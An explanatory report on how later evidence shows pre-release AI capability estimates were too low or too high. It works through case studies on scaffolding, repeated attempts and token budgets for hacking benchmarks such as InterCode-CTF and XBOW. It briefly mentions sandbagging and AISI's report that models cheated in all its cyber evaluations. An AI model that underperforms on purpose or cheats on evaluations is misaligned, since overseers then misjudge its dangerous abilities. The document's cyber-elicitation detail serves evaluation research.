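# Were AI capability tests too low or too high? What later evidence shows about pre-release estimates

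## How later evidence can show that an estimate was too low or too high

A pre-deployment capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do before its public release. The models tested are mostly frontier large language models, meaning the most capable of their day. Testers worry most about abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks, or carrying out AI research with no human in charge. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes capability evaluations, which concern what systems can and cannot do, from impact evaluations, which follow a system into real settings and measure how its help affects the people who use it.

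Some tests resemble written exams. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, describes two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions, one in biology and one in chemistry. Human experts score 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. In other tests, the model works as an agent, using tools to complete a long task such as an attack on a simulated computer network. The most expensive tests involve human participants. In a human uplift study, one group uses the model and another has only the internet, and the uplift is how much better the first group does.

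Developers do much of this testing in-house, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Governments and non-profits such as METR also test models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the end of 2025. In the United States, a centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), then called CAISI and now CAISSI, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. But developers choose whether to take part in this outside testing. The White House's framework for testing hacking ability, finalised in August 2026, is voluntary, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. A month later, in *OpenAI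 and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, Kelly (2026) relayed reports that AISI would get no access to new models from those two companies. The number of pre-release estimates for a model therefore depends partly on its developer.

### From a score to a verdict

A test score leads to action only through a safety framework, a policy in which a developer sets out in advance which abilities it would treat as dangerous and what it will do if it finds them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all published one. These policies centre on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer has to put stronger safeguards in place. A typical threshold is the ability to give significant help to people with only a basic technical background who want to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

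The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an April 2025 report on practice among the large developers, describes how testers usually get from scores to a judgment about a model's risk. They first compare the new model with an older one that the developer already judged safe, and if the new one scores consistently lower on the relevant benchmarks, they can stop there. Otherwise they check whether the model can supply the bottleneck skills, meaning the difficult ones that experts believe an attacker would need to cause harm. If the model supplies every such skill they can identify, they may run a threat simulation, in which novices attempt a harmless version of the whole sequence of steps, some with the model and some without. In practice, testers often run these stages in parallel or out of order.

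Someone has to decide what score counts as supplying a skill, and human experts' scores are a common yardstick. Suppose virologists average 40% on a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions, and the developer sets its threshold at 35% to leave a margin for error. A model that scores 30% is released without the extra safeguards, while one that scores 38% gets further tests or the safeguards. If the true figures were ten points higher than the measured ones, the first model would be above the threshold, but a model that scored 5% would still be well below it. The Frontier Model Forum makes the same point about models far from a threshold. It adds that developers may deliberately send too many models on for deeper testing, since missing a dangerous ability is worse than running an unnecessary test.

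Staged testing can underestimate a model's abilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) comments on one framework that calls for in-depth tests if preliminary ones "cannot rule out proficiency in hazardous capabilities". The framework places the techniques for bringing out a model's full ability in the in-depth stage. If the preliminary round runs without them, a model that does poorly there never gets the in-depth tests. The reviewers gave the framework half marks on this point because it offered no evidence that its testers' effort would match an attacker's.

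### Signed error

The size and direction of a mistake fit in one number:

signed error = earlier estimate − value that later evidence supports

The signed error is the original score minus the later one, so it is negative when the estimate was too low and positive when it was too high. Suppose testers report that a model solves 30% of a set of hacking tasks, and six months later another team gets 55% with the same model and tasks but better software around the model. The signed error is 30 − 55 = −25 percentage points. Now suppose a developer reports that a model scores 70% on a set of medical questions, but an auditor finds that some of the questions had leaked into the training data, and the model scores 50% on the rest. The signed error is 70 − 50 = +20 percentage points.

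Percentage points are a good way to measure an estimate's error when the score has a maximum. A ratio is clearer for a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the time skilled humans need, that a model completes at a stated success rate. If the estimate was two hours and the later value is four, the estimate was too low by a factor of two. When the estimate is a judgment about whether a model reached a threshold, the error has a direction but no size. If the developer concluded that the model had not reached the threshold and later evidence shows that the same model had, the estimate was too low.

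The later value is an estimate as well. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that a score is an inference about ability, although people often present it as a direct measurement. Classical test theory, the statistical model behind most reported averages, treats an observed score as a true score plus random error that averages out to zero. For AI systems Jo and Wilson add terms that do not average out:

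φ = θ + s(x) + r(h) + g(c) + … + ε

Here φ is the observed score on a question and θ is the model's underlying ability on it. The term s is a shift from the wording of the question, r is a shift from settings such as how randomly the model chooses words, g is a shift from the surrounding context, and ε is random noise. Subtracting one test's score from another's on the same model and question removes θ and leaves the difference between their shifts, plus noise. So a signed error gives the distance between the first test and the second, which is the distance from the truth only if the second test has no shift of its own. In the hacking example, if the second team also left some ability untapped, the real shortfall is larger than 25 points.

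A difference between an estimate and a later result is evidence of an error only if it is larger than noise would easily produce. AISI usually runs each task ten times, takes the success rate per task, and divides the standard deviation of those rates by the square root of the number of tasks to get the standard error. With 40 tasks and a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error is 0.4/√40, or about six points. A score five points higher on 40 fresh tasks of the same kind would therefore not show that the first estimate was too low.

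### Best achievable performance and effect in typical use

An estimate can describe either a model's best achievable performance, which is what a capable, well-resourced user could get from it, or its effect in typical use, which is the difference it makes to ordinary users doing real work.

Elicitation is the effort testers make to get a model's best performance. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the usual methods. Testers write prompts that encourage the model to plan, give it a command line or internet access, collect many answers and keep the best, or have several copies of the model criticise one another. They also build a scaffold, which is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. According to AISI, research has estimated that the gains are about equal to those from training the model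 with five to twenty times as much computation. Too little of this effort, called under-elicitation, leaves the score below what the model can do. A model may also underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging and has the same effect on the score.

The Frontier Model Forum says the effort put into a test should depend on what relevant attackers would realistically invest. Some developers therefore keep a version of the model that refuses few requests, because they reason that an attacker could get round the refusals anyway. But outsiders' techniques improve after a release, often quickly, so an ability that was out of reach at launch may be within reach months later. Whether such a late gain shows that the estimate was wrong depends on what the developer claimed. The gain doesn't contradict a claim that the model cannot do something with present tools, but it does contradict a claim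 that the model needs no extra safeguards, because that claim has to hold for as long as people can use the model.

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) treats any provider's evaluation as a lower bound, since a third party with a better scaffold or more computation can exceed it. That is mostly right for best achievable performance, but not when something has inflated the score. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a cheated task counts as a success if the graders miss the cheating. Elicitation can also make an estimate too high. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and blocs, warns that testers can misestimate a model by eliciting too little or by overfitting, which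 means tuning their methods so closely to the test items that the gain does not carry over to anything else.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists limitations that could make its estimates too low or too high. AISI says it may be underestimating the ceiling of what models can do because it often cannot fine-tune them (give them extra training), does not use the maximum amount of computation and does not always build a special scaffold. It also cautions that results from controlled tasks may not carry over to real settings, where delay, cost and the difficulty of fitting a model into existing systems matter. Both caveats can hold because the first concerns the best performance a model can reach and the second concerns typical use.

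In a hypothetical example, a developer tests a model on 100 software repairs and it completes 40. The developer concludes that a skilled user could get the model to do about 40% of such repairs, and that programmers who adopt it will save about 40% of the time they spend on them. A well-funded team then gives the same model a better scaffold and ten times the token budget (the cap on how much text it may read and write, measured in word fragments called tokens), and it completes 65 of the same 100 repairs. A separate trial randomly assigns 200 programmers to work with or without the model, and those who have it finish their repairs in 10% less time.

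| What the estimate was about | Estimate | Later value | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best achievable performance (share of repairs completed) | 40% | 65% | −25 points |
| Effect in typical use (working time saved) | 40% | 10% | +30 points |

The programmers in the trial had to check the model's work, used its default settings, and worked on repairs with vaguer instructions than the test items had. None of this changes what the well-funded team achieved. Averaging the two errors would give a meaningless figure of +2.5 points.

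Some thresholds do not fall clearly on one side of this line. The weapons threshold above concerns people with a basic technical background, so it depends on what a motivated novice could get out of the model. That is probably more than the average user gets and less than a specialist team gets. Neither a specialist's success nor a trial on mildly interested volunteers therefore settles whether a model meets the threshold.

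### Which evidence bears on which quantity

Later evidence comes in roughly six kinds.

| Later evidence | What it consists of | Quantity it bears on | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' discoveries | People find prompts or tools that get more from a released model | Best achievable performance | Too low |
| Misuse | Attackers use the model in a real operation | Best achievable performance, in those attackers' hands | Mostly too low |
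| Repeat tests with more effort | Testers raise the token budget or improve the scaffold | Best achievable performance | Mostly too low |
| Trials with people | Researchers compare people who have the model with people who lack it | Effect in typical use, for people like the participants | Either |
| Audits of old scores | Reviewers look for faulty questions, leaked answers or cheating | The score itself, and so any claim that rests on it | Either |
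| Production data | The developer examines how the model behaves with real users | Effect in typical use | Either |

The last column is lopsided because one working demonstration refutes the claim that a model cannot do something, while no number of failed attempts proves it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) records the judgement that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. Evidence about the best performance a model can achieve can therefore show that an estimate was too low far more easily than that it was too high, even before considering which corrections people publish.

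Each kind of evidence can mislead. A successful attack shows what a model and its human operators did together, and it may be hard to tell how much the model contributed. Trials can err in either direction. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a small trial may miss a real effect in the statistical noise, and that organisers of a weapons-related trial remove obstacles a real attacker would face by supplying a laboratory, materials and a clear goal. Production data cover only what people chose to ask for. If users have learned not to bring a model certain problems, the data will make the model look better at those problems than it is.

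### When two results are like for like

Each case in the following sections should meet four conditions. If it fails one, the gap between the two numbers may have some cause other than a mistaken estimate. The case can often still show whether the estimate was too low or too high, but seldom by how much.

The earlier and later evidence should concern the same model version. Carro and colleagues ask evaluators to state a system's name, its version and whether it is a base model or a fine-tuned variant. Matching versions is difficult in practice because AISI sometimes tests a snapshot from before the public release, and developers may update a model afterwards under the same name. If the later result comes from an improved successor, the improvement will look like an error in the first estimate.

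They should also concern the same claim. "Completes 40% of these tasks" and "saves programmers 40% of their time" are different claims, as the repair example showed, and so are "helps an expert" and "helps a novice". The scoring has to match too. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science holds that evaluators should always keep scoring rules and graders the same across a comparison, but that prompts and settings may differ between models when the aim is to find each one's best performance. On that reasoning, a repeat test with a larger budget is a fair check on an estimate of best performance if success means the same thing both times.

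Interpreting a later score requires knowing how much effort went into the first test. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capability, argues that without its elicitation conditions, a capability claim "is really just a claim about a testing configuration". The audit cites METR's finding that, on certain agent tasks, differences in elicitation affected results much more than differences between model versions did. A usable record gives at least the tools, settings, number of attempts and token budget. Without that record, a higher score later still shows that the model could do more than the first score suggested, but not whether the first testers tried too little or better tools arrived afterwards.

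Finally, safeguards should be on in both tests or off in both, because a refusal lowers a score without lowering the ability behind it. NIST says that developers frequently give the US centre models with reduced or removed safeguards. This makes sense for measuring what a model could do in the worst case, but the public product may behave quite differently. Suppose a model completes 60% of a set of hacking tasks with its safeguards off, and outsiders who try the released version get 20%. The 40-point gap measures how well the safeguards work, and treating it as a signed error of +40 would mistake their success for a failure of the test.

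## GPT-3 and GPT-4 era models: abilities found by users and by better agent software

Users discovered some of the best-known early surprises about language models. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a model that produces text by predicting what comes next, and people soon found that it could write code for web pages from plain-English descriptions. One user asked for a page with a table of national GDP figures and a red button. Another got a small working app by describing what it should do.

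*Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* (Matuschak, 2023) quotes a news account, from an unnamed outlet, of remarks at a generative AI conference by Dario Amodei, who was OpenAI's vice president of research before he co-founded Anthropic. According to that account, OpenAI noticed during training that GPT-3 could speak Italian and write Python, neither of which it had expected. It learned only after the release, from a user's tweet, that the model could also make websites in JavaScript. Amodei concluded that a company has to "deploy it to a million people before you discover some of the things" a model can do. He worried that a developer could build a model that was very good at cyberattacks and not know it.

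The account mentions no pre-release test of GPT-3's JavaScript, so there is no earlier number to compare with the later one. If OpenAI's ignorance of this ability counts as an estimate that GPT-3 could not build websites, that estimate was too low by an amount that can't be determined.

Step-by-step reasoning is a slightly different case, because people discovered a better way to prompt the model. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its intermediate steps before answering, tends to improve its answers to problems with several steps. Matuschak, citing a 2023 paper by Samuel Bowman, notes that this technique came well after GPT-3's development. Tests that had asked GPT-3 for an immediate answer therefore probably scored its reasoning too low. Results from before and after the discovery are directly comparable as far as the model goes, since changing the prompt doesn't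 change the model.

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), a group at Anthropic that included Amodei, gave a reason to expect such surprises. A model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls predictably as developers scale up training, but the model's specific abilities are much harder to forecast. A developer may therefore know roughly how well its next model will predict text and still have to test for each skill separately, which requires someone to think of the skill first.

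### METR's experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agents, March 2024

By 2024 testers had begun to measure how much a model's score could change with better training and software. METR, a non-profit tester, published one such experiment in March of that year. It wanted to know how large a safety margin developers should leave after a dangerous-capability test to allow for later improvements, including any made by someone who steals the model.

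METR assembled 195 tasks in 12 families. They included computer work, such as repairing faulty servers or cloning a simple web game, as well as difficult science questions, puzzles that required web browsing, and rough numerical estimates. Question answering and reasoning accounted for 61% of the weight and hacking for only 2%, so the results provide little direct evidence about dangerous abilities. METR did not use the tasks to develop its agents. Each attempt had a limit of 500,000 tokens, by which point the agents' scores had stopped rising.

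METR first compared two versions of GPT-4 using its simplest scaffold, which let the model run commands and Python code. The base model, which OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions, succeeded on 5% of tasks (±2 points), and the June 2023 version succeeded on 30% (±6 points). METR put the gain at 26 points, about as much as it saw from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best scaffold.

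The second comparison kept the June 2023 model and improved the scaffold. METR switched to OpenAI's chat format, then added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. In the final version, the agent proposed eight actions at every step and took the one that a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, scored highest. These changes raised the success rate from 30% to 38%, again give or take 6 points, but the gain was not statistically significant. A rough calculation that treats the two margins as independent gives a true gain of between zero and about 16 points, compared with about 20 to 32 points from OpenAI's training.

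So a tester who had measured only the raw model would have made an error of about −26 points. This compares two versions of a model, since the extra training changed it, and it matters mainly to developers who test before training is finished. METR also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, which may have made the gap look bigger than it was. The scaffolding result is a like-for-like comparison. Its error is −8 points, though the true error might be zero.

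METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to raise an agent's ability dramatically once a developer has trained the model competently for this kind of work. It still expected substantial room for improvement, partly because it could fine-tune the models only through OpenAI's limited public service. The experiment also showed that a scaffold can lower a score, since two popular open-source agents, AutoGPT and one built on the LangChain toolkit, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model.

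### InterCode-CTF: 29%, 72%, 95%

METR's small scaffolding gain contrasts with results on a hacking benchmark in the same year. The benchmark, InterCode-CTF, was released in August 2023 and consists of 100 capture-the-flag puzzles from picoCTF, a practice site for high-school students. In each puzzle, the solver must find and submit a short string, the flag, hidden in something like an encrypted message, a program or a web page.

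The usual account relies on three results from 2024. In March, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 29% of the puzzles they used, and suggested that the models' ability to exploit computer systems was low. In September, Abramovich and colleagues reached 72% with EnIGMA, a scaffold whose main new feature was a set of interactive tools for the model. In December, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues reported 95% with much simpler software in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*. The benchmark's creators had already reported 40% with GPT-4 in 2023.

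| Result | Model | Scaffold | Attempts per puzzle | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, October 2023 | GPT-4 | Original InterCode agent, up to 10 actions | One | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Phuong and colleagues, March 2024 | Gemini 1.0 | DeepMind's agent | Not given by Turtayev and colleagues | 24 of 81 (29%) |
| Abramovich and colleagues, September 2024 | Not given by Turtayev and colleagues | EnIGMA, with interactive tools | One | 72 of 100 (72%) |
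| Turtayev and colleagues, December 2024 | GPT-4o, with o1-preview writing the plan | ReAct&Plan, up to 30 turns | Up to five | 81 of 85 (95%) |

The rows differ in nearly everything, including the set of puzzles. Turtayev and colleagues dropped 15 of the original 100, mostly because the puzzles needed online resources that were no longer available. If EnIGMA failed all 15, it solved 72 of the remaining 85, or 85%, and its gap to the December result shrinks from 23 points to 10. DeepMind dropped more puzzles. Turtayev and colleagues say it excluded the same 15 and seven others, which would leave 78, but its score is out of 81.

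DeepMind's score probably understated the best Gemini 1.0 could do, since the same kind of software helped every model that Turtayev and colleagues tried it on. The size of the underestimate is unknown, and the 66-point rise from 29% to 95% can't be used to estimate it because the later agent never used Gemini 1.0.

### Separating better elicitation from newer models

Turtayev and colleagues also ran the original InterCode agent on several newer models. This agent allowed up to ten actions per puzzle, showed the model only its last five actions, and cut the output of each command to 500 characters. In a single attempt at 85 puzzles, GPT-4's June 2023 version solved 40 (47%), GPT-4o's August 2024 version solved 26 (30%), and o1-preview, a reasoning model from September 2024, solved 49 (57%). GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4 despite being more than a year newer, so a newer model did not guarantee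 a better score.

The simplest improvement was to let the model try again. The agent often solved a puzzle on one attempt and failed it on the next with identical settings. When it had ten attempts per puzzle and needed only one success, the share of puzzles solved rose from 47% to 62% with GPT-4 and from 30% to 50% with GPT-4o.

Turtayev and colleagues then rebuilt the agent:

- They showed the model its full history and allowed up to 3,500 characters of output from each command.
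- They installed the hacking tools and Python packages that the model kept trying to use.
- They used an OpenAI feature that forces answers into a fixed format, which produced fewer broken commands and badly submitted flags.
- They adopted ReAct, a method in which the model writes a short piece of reasoning before every action. This is step-by-step reasoning in a form suited to agents, and they judged it their most significant improvement.
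- They added a planning step, written once in the middle of the attempt, and raised the limit to 30 turns.

One of their tests removed o1-preview from the planning step and used GPT-4o throughout. It makes a clean comparison with the old agent possible.

| Agent around GPT-4o (same 85 puzzles) | Attempts | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Original InterCode agent | One | 26 (30%) |
| Original InterCode agent | Up to ten | 43 (50%) |
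| ReAct&Plan, with GPT-4o also writing the plan | Up to five | 79 (92%) |
| ReAct&Plan, with o1-preview writing the plan | Up to five | 81 (95%) |

Of the 55 extra puzzles solved between the first row and the last, 17 came from repeated attempts, 36 from the new agent and two from the newer planning model. The new agent's share may be slightly understated, because it had five attempts while the old agent had ten. For GPT-4o, the first and third rows are directly comparable, and the signed error is 30 − 92 = −62 points. For GPT-4, the paper supports a smaller error of −15 points, from repeated attempts alone.

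It is harder to divide the agent's 36 puzzles among its individual features. When Turtayev and colleagues removed features from the finished agent one at a time, removing the fixed answer format caused the largest loss, eight puzzles. Removing the plan, the extra packages or the longer time limit lowered the total by three each. These losses add up to much less than the whole gain because the features partly make up for one another, and a difference of two or three puzzles could easily be chance.

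Scaffolding added 62 points here and only 8 in METR's experiment because METR started with a much better agent. METR's simplest agent had a working command line, Python and 500,000 tokens, while the original InterCode agent retained little of what it had done five steps earlier. There is a lot to gain from improving a bad scaffold, but there may be little to gain once the scaffold is decent. Some of the difference may also come from the tasks, since METR's covered a much wider range of work than short hacking puzzles.

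One objection to the 95% score is that the puzzles or their answers may have leaked into the models' training data. The team became suspicious when an early agent submitted flags belonging to other puzzles, so it told an agent to submit flags without solving anything. The agent got nine right, seven of them within two turns. Without those nine puzzles, the final agent would still have solved at least 72 of 76, or about 95%. But this test can't detect whether a model partly remembers a method, and the team thinks the training data probably included part of the benchmark. That may help explain why GPT models scored above Gemini.

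The other objection is overfitting. Turtayev and colleagues improved the agent by reading its logs, and they don't describe keeping any puzzles separate for the final score, so some of the gain may be specific to these 85 puzzles. METR, which did keep its tasks separate, found a much smaller effect, although it also started from a better agent.

Turtayev and colleagues say their result contradicts earlier research suggesting that frontier models could not do cybersecurity. The result shows that the 29% score was a poor guide to what models of the period could do on these puzzles. It doesn't show that DeepMind was wrong about real attacks, since high-school exercises with a hidden answer are very different from breaking into a defended network. Turtayev and colleagues recommend using harder benchmarks to track risk in future.

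As on InterCode-CTF, scores on a hacking benchmark from Meta rose sharply in 2024. Turtayev and colleagues cite Naptime, a project by Google's Project Zero security team, which raised the scores that June with better agent design. The score went from 5% to 100% on one class of memory bugs and from 24% to 76% on a harder class, giving errors of −95 and −52 points. Turtayev and colleagues do not name the models used for the earlier and later scores, so some of the gain may come from a newer model.

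### Cheap improvements to an open model, 2025

Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade Research redesigned the agent by hand. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested how far an attacker could get with little computation and no help from experts or a stronger model. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, a model anyone can download and modify, inside an existing hacking agent. They improved the agent using 54 InterCode-CTF puzzles and scored it on another 36, which addresses the overfitting objection better than the 2024 work did.

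An attacker in this position can improve the agent in five ways:

1. **Repeat the attempt** and keep any success.
2. **Allow more rounds of interaction** within each attempt.
3. **Refine the prompt**, by having the model read its last failed attempt and rewrite its own instructions.
4. **Retrain the model** on its own successful attempts.
5. **Redesign the workflow**, by having the model propose new versions of the agent and keeping those that do well on the practice puzzles.

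Hacking suits this kind of improvement because success is usually obvious. The attacker either has the hidden information or doesn't, so the agent can learn from its own results without a human judge.

Wei and colleagues estimate the effect of repetition from 12 recorded attempts at each puzzle. If c of them succeeded, the chance that at least one of k attempts drawn from the 12 is a success is

pass@k = 1 − C(12 − c, k) / C(12, k)

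where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A puzzle that the agent solves in 3 attempts out of 12 counts as 25% with one attempt. With five attempts it counts as 1 − 126/792, or 84%, without any change to the model or the agent. Returns diminish after that, and extra rounds within one attempt have their own limit, because the agent often gets stuck repeating the same command.

The agent started at 58% with one attempt and up to 20 rounds. Wei and colleagues report a relative gain of more than 40%, to above about 81%, using at most eight hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, at a cost of less than $36. The first score therefore underestimated the agent's best achievable performance by at least about 23 points, and the two scores are directly comparable.

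Prompt refinement gave the largest gain within the budget, beating simple repetition with only one extra call to the model after each failure. Retraining on just 33 successful attempts also raised scores on puzzles the model had not seen. Longer training made the model's attempts too similar, which reduced the benefit of repeating them. Automatic workflow redesign helped on average, but its results varied erratically between versions.

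The 23-point figure could be too high or too low. The test had only 36 puzzles, each worth almost three points, and the result reported for each method was its best on those same puzzles, which favours lucky runs. But a real attacker could do better with expert help or a stronger model.

The benefit of repeated attempts also depends on the target. An attacker can repeatedly attack a program copied to their own computer, but a login page may lock the account after a few failures. Wei and colleagues call targets like the login page stateful and assume that the attacker gets only one attempt. Some of the gain then disappears, and the rest has to come from work done beforehand, such as retraining, which costs more. A score that counts any success in ten attempts is therefore a good estimate for the copied program but too high for a stateful target.

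Developers' own tests had improved by then, at least in the number of attempts. Wei and colleagues record 12 attempts per task in OpenAI's report on o3 and o4-mini and 30 in Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The British and American AI safety institutes used 10 attempts and up to 100 rounds in their joint pre-release test of OpenAI's o1. None of the three teams refined prompts, retrained the model on its own successes or redesigned the workflow. Wei and colleagues recommend that testers at least increase attempts and rounds until the score stops rising, and show that it has. The UK institute has since repeated some of its own tests with larger token budgets.

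### How much specialised scaffolds added by July 2026

Ordinary coding assistants can now run commands, read the output, write scripts and try again, which is much of what Turtayev and colleagues had to build. *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026) tested how much a purpose-built hacking scaffold adds to that, using XBOW, a set of 104 deliberately vulnerable web applications, each with a hidden flag. Each run used a new random flag, so a model could not succeed by remembering an old one.

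They first ran GPT-5 in three general coding agents, with no security features added, and put each agent through the whole set twice. OpenAI's Codex solved 70 applications on each pass, OpenCode solved 57 and then 54, and Pi solved 58 and then 46. They then compared Codex with the published scores of two specialised systems that used the same or nearly the same model. MAPTA divides the work among several cooperating agents, and PentestGPT V2 adds planning, memory and a structured search through possible attacks.

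| Model | Codex, average of single passes | Specialised system | Difference | Codex, solved in either of two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.3% | MAPTA, 76.9% | 9.6 points | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.8% | PentestGPT V2, 85.0% | 5.2 points | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | None with this model | | 95.2% |

A tester using plain Codex would have underestimated GPT-5 by 9.6 points on this benchmark, and GPT-5.2 by 5.2 points, relative to the specialised system. Both gaps are much smaller than the 62 points that GPT-4o gained on InterCode-CTF. Running Codex twice and counting either success more than closed both gaps. A second pass costs more, though, and MAPTA was slightly cheaper per application than a single Codex pass.

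These scores are only partly comparable. The researchers took the scores for MAPTA and PentestGPT V2 from the published papers, which used different budgets and settings, instead of rerunning the systems. They also repaired about 40 of the 104 applications to make them run, so their copy of the benchmark differs from the one behind the published scores. Two passes also leave a lot of noise, since GPT-5 with Codex solved 22 applications on only one of the two.

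The choice of general agent mattered more than specialisation. With GPT-5, Codex averaged 17 points above Pi, nearly twice MAPTA's advantage over Codex. All the models in the study came from OpenAI, which may favour Codex, OpenAI's own agent. Extra effort sometimes worsened results, as it had with the open-source agents in METR's experiment. Detailed security instructions cut Codex's results from 70 applications on both passes to 64 and 58, and raised its costs. A tester who added those instructions to get the model's best performance would have underestimated what it could do.

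A newer model raised the score more than any specialised scaffold did. Codex went from 67.3% with GPT-5 to 92.3% with GPT-5.5, though the researchers also raised the spending limit from $0.75 to $5 per application. Most of the gain did not depend on the higher limit, because GPT-5.5 solved 89 of the 104 applications (86%) for no more than $0.75 each. At 92.3%, a better scaffold could add only about 8 points on this benchmark, so a small gap between scaffolds there would be weak evidence of how much a better one might add on harder targets.

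## UK AI Security Institute tests repeated with larger budgets

A better scaffold or a longer run can improve a model's performance. In 2026 AISI ran frontier models on several sets of tasks with token budgets far above usual and tracked how the scores changed. Because the models and tasks stayed the same, these comparisons are much closer to like for like than the 2024 hacking results.

### Why a cap stops the longest tasks first

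A token budget counts what a model reads as well as what it writes. An agent normally rereads the record of its work before each action, so the total climbs quickly. Once that record is 100,000 tokens long, 25 more actions use 2.5 million tokens, the cap AISI chose for tracking progress on its hacking puzzles. Testers use compaction, in which the model replaces older parts of the record with a summary, to keep the record from outgrowing what the model can take in at once.

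Longer tasks take more actions and reach the cap sooner. For AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a post from mid-2026, researchers took 78 hacking puzzles and 211 of METR's software tasks and found the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each one. They then compared that minimum with the time a skilled person takes:

tokens needed ≈ a × (human time)^b

Here a is a constant and b is between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. AISI also offers a rule of thumb that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour's work takes millions and a week's work takes billions. This rule is only a loose illustration, because it rises faster than the fitted exponents allow, which is at most sixty times as many tokens for an hour's work as for a one-minute task. Individual tasks also vary a lot around the trend.

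AISI's clearest example is The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A model that fails with 10 million may lack the skill or may have run out of tokens, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

### The study with Irregular, March 2026

AISI first reported the effect together with Irregular, a firm with its own private hacking tests. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each organisation ran part of its test set on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one round in which the model acts and sees the result.

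Until then, extra budget had rarely mattered, because models lost track of their work or could not recover from a mistake. The recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than typical ones. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A test that stopped at 10 million tokens would therefore have underestimated the share of tasks solved by about 8 percentage points. The error in the average success rate could differ, since an agent may solve a task on only one attempt in several.

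AISI found that success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of points. In its example, a model scores 5% at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt, so the gain per token looks poor at large budgets even though the line on a logarithmic chart stays straight.

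It is less clear how far the straight-line trend continues. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on The Last Ones and a second simulated network and found no plateau. In later data on The Last Ones, two of five models levelled off before 100 million tokens: Claude Sonnet 4.5, which got stuck early, and Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had already completed most of the steps. *When Agents Slow Down* (September 2026), an independent study, gave agents up to 100 million tokens on fourteen open-ended research and programming problems. The agents kept improving, but at most logarithmically, and the gain per doubling shrank as the budget grew.

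The March study was also limited to hacking, and AISI could not say precisely how much of the gain came from its scaffold and how much from the models. The study made enough attempts to show the effect but too few to estimate any one success rate precisely.

### The wider sweep

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues extended the test beyond hacking in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They ran three Claude Opus models and three from OpenAI's GPT-5 series, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Each model attempted every task five times in each of two conditions. In one, the model learned after each submission whether its answer was correct, and in the other it learned only that the answer had been saved. The model could submit up to 999 answers, and the researchers counted a task as solved if any of them was right.

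The gains below run from the top of the usual budget range to the largest budget tested, averaged over the six models.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.0 | Command-line work | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
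| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| HealthBench Hard | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The table shows only small gains on the two software benchmarks, while AISI's post reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on them by about 25%. Most of the difference comes from the starting budgets. One million tokens is near the bottom of the usual range for both benchmarks, while the table starts from the top. Testers would therefore have underestimated performance considerably with the shortest published limits but hardly at all with the longest.

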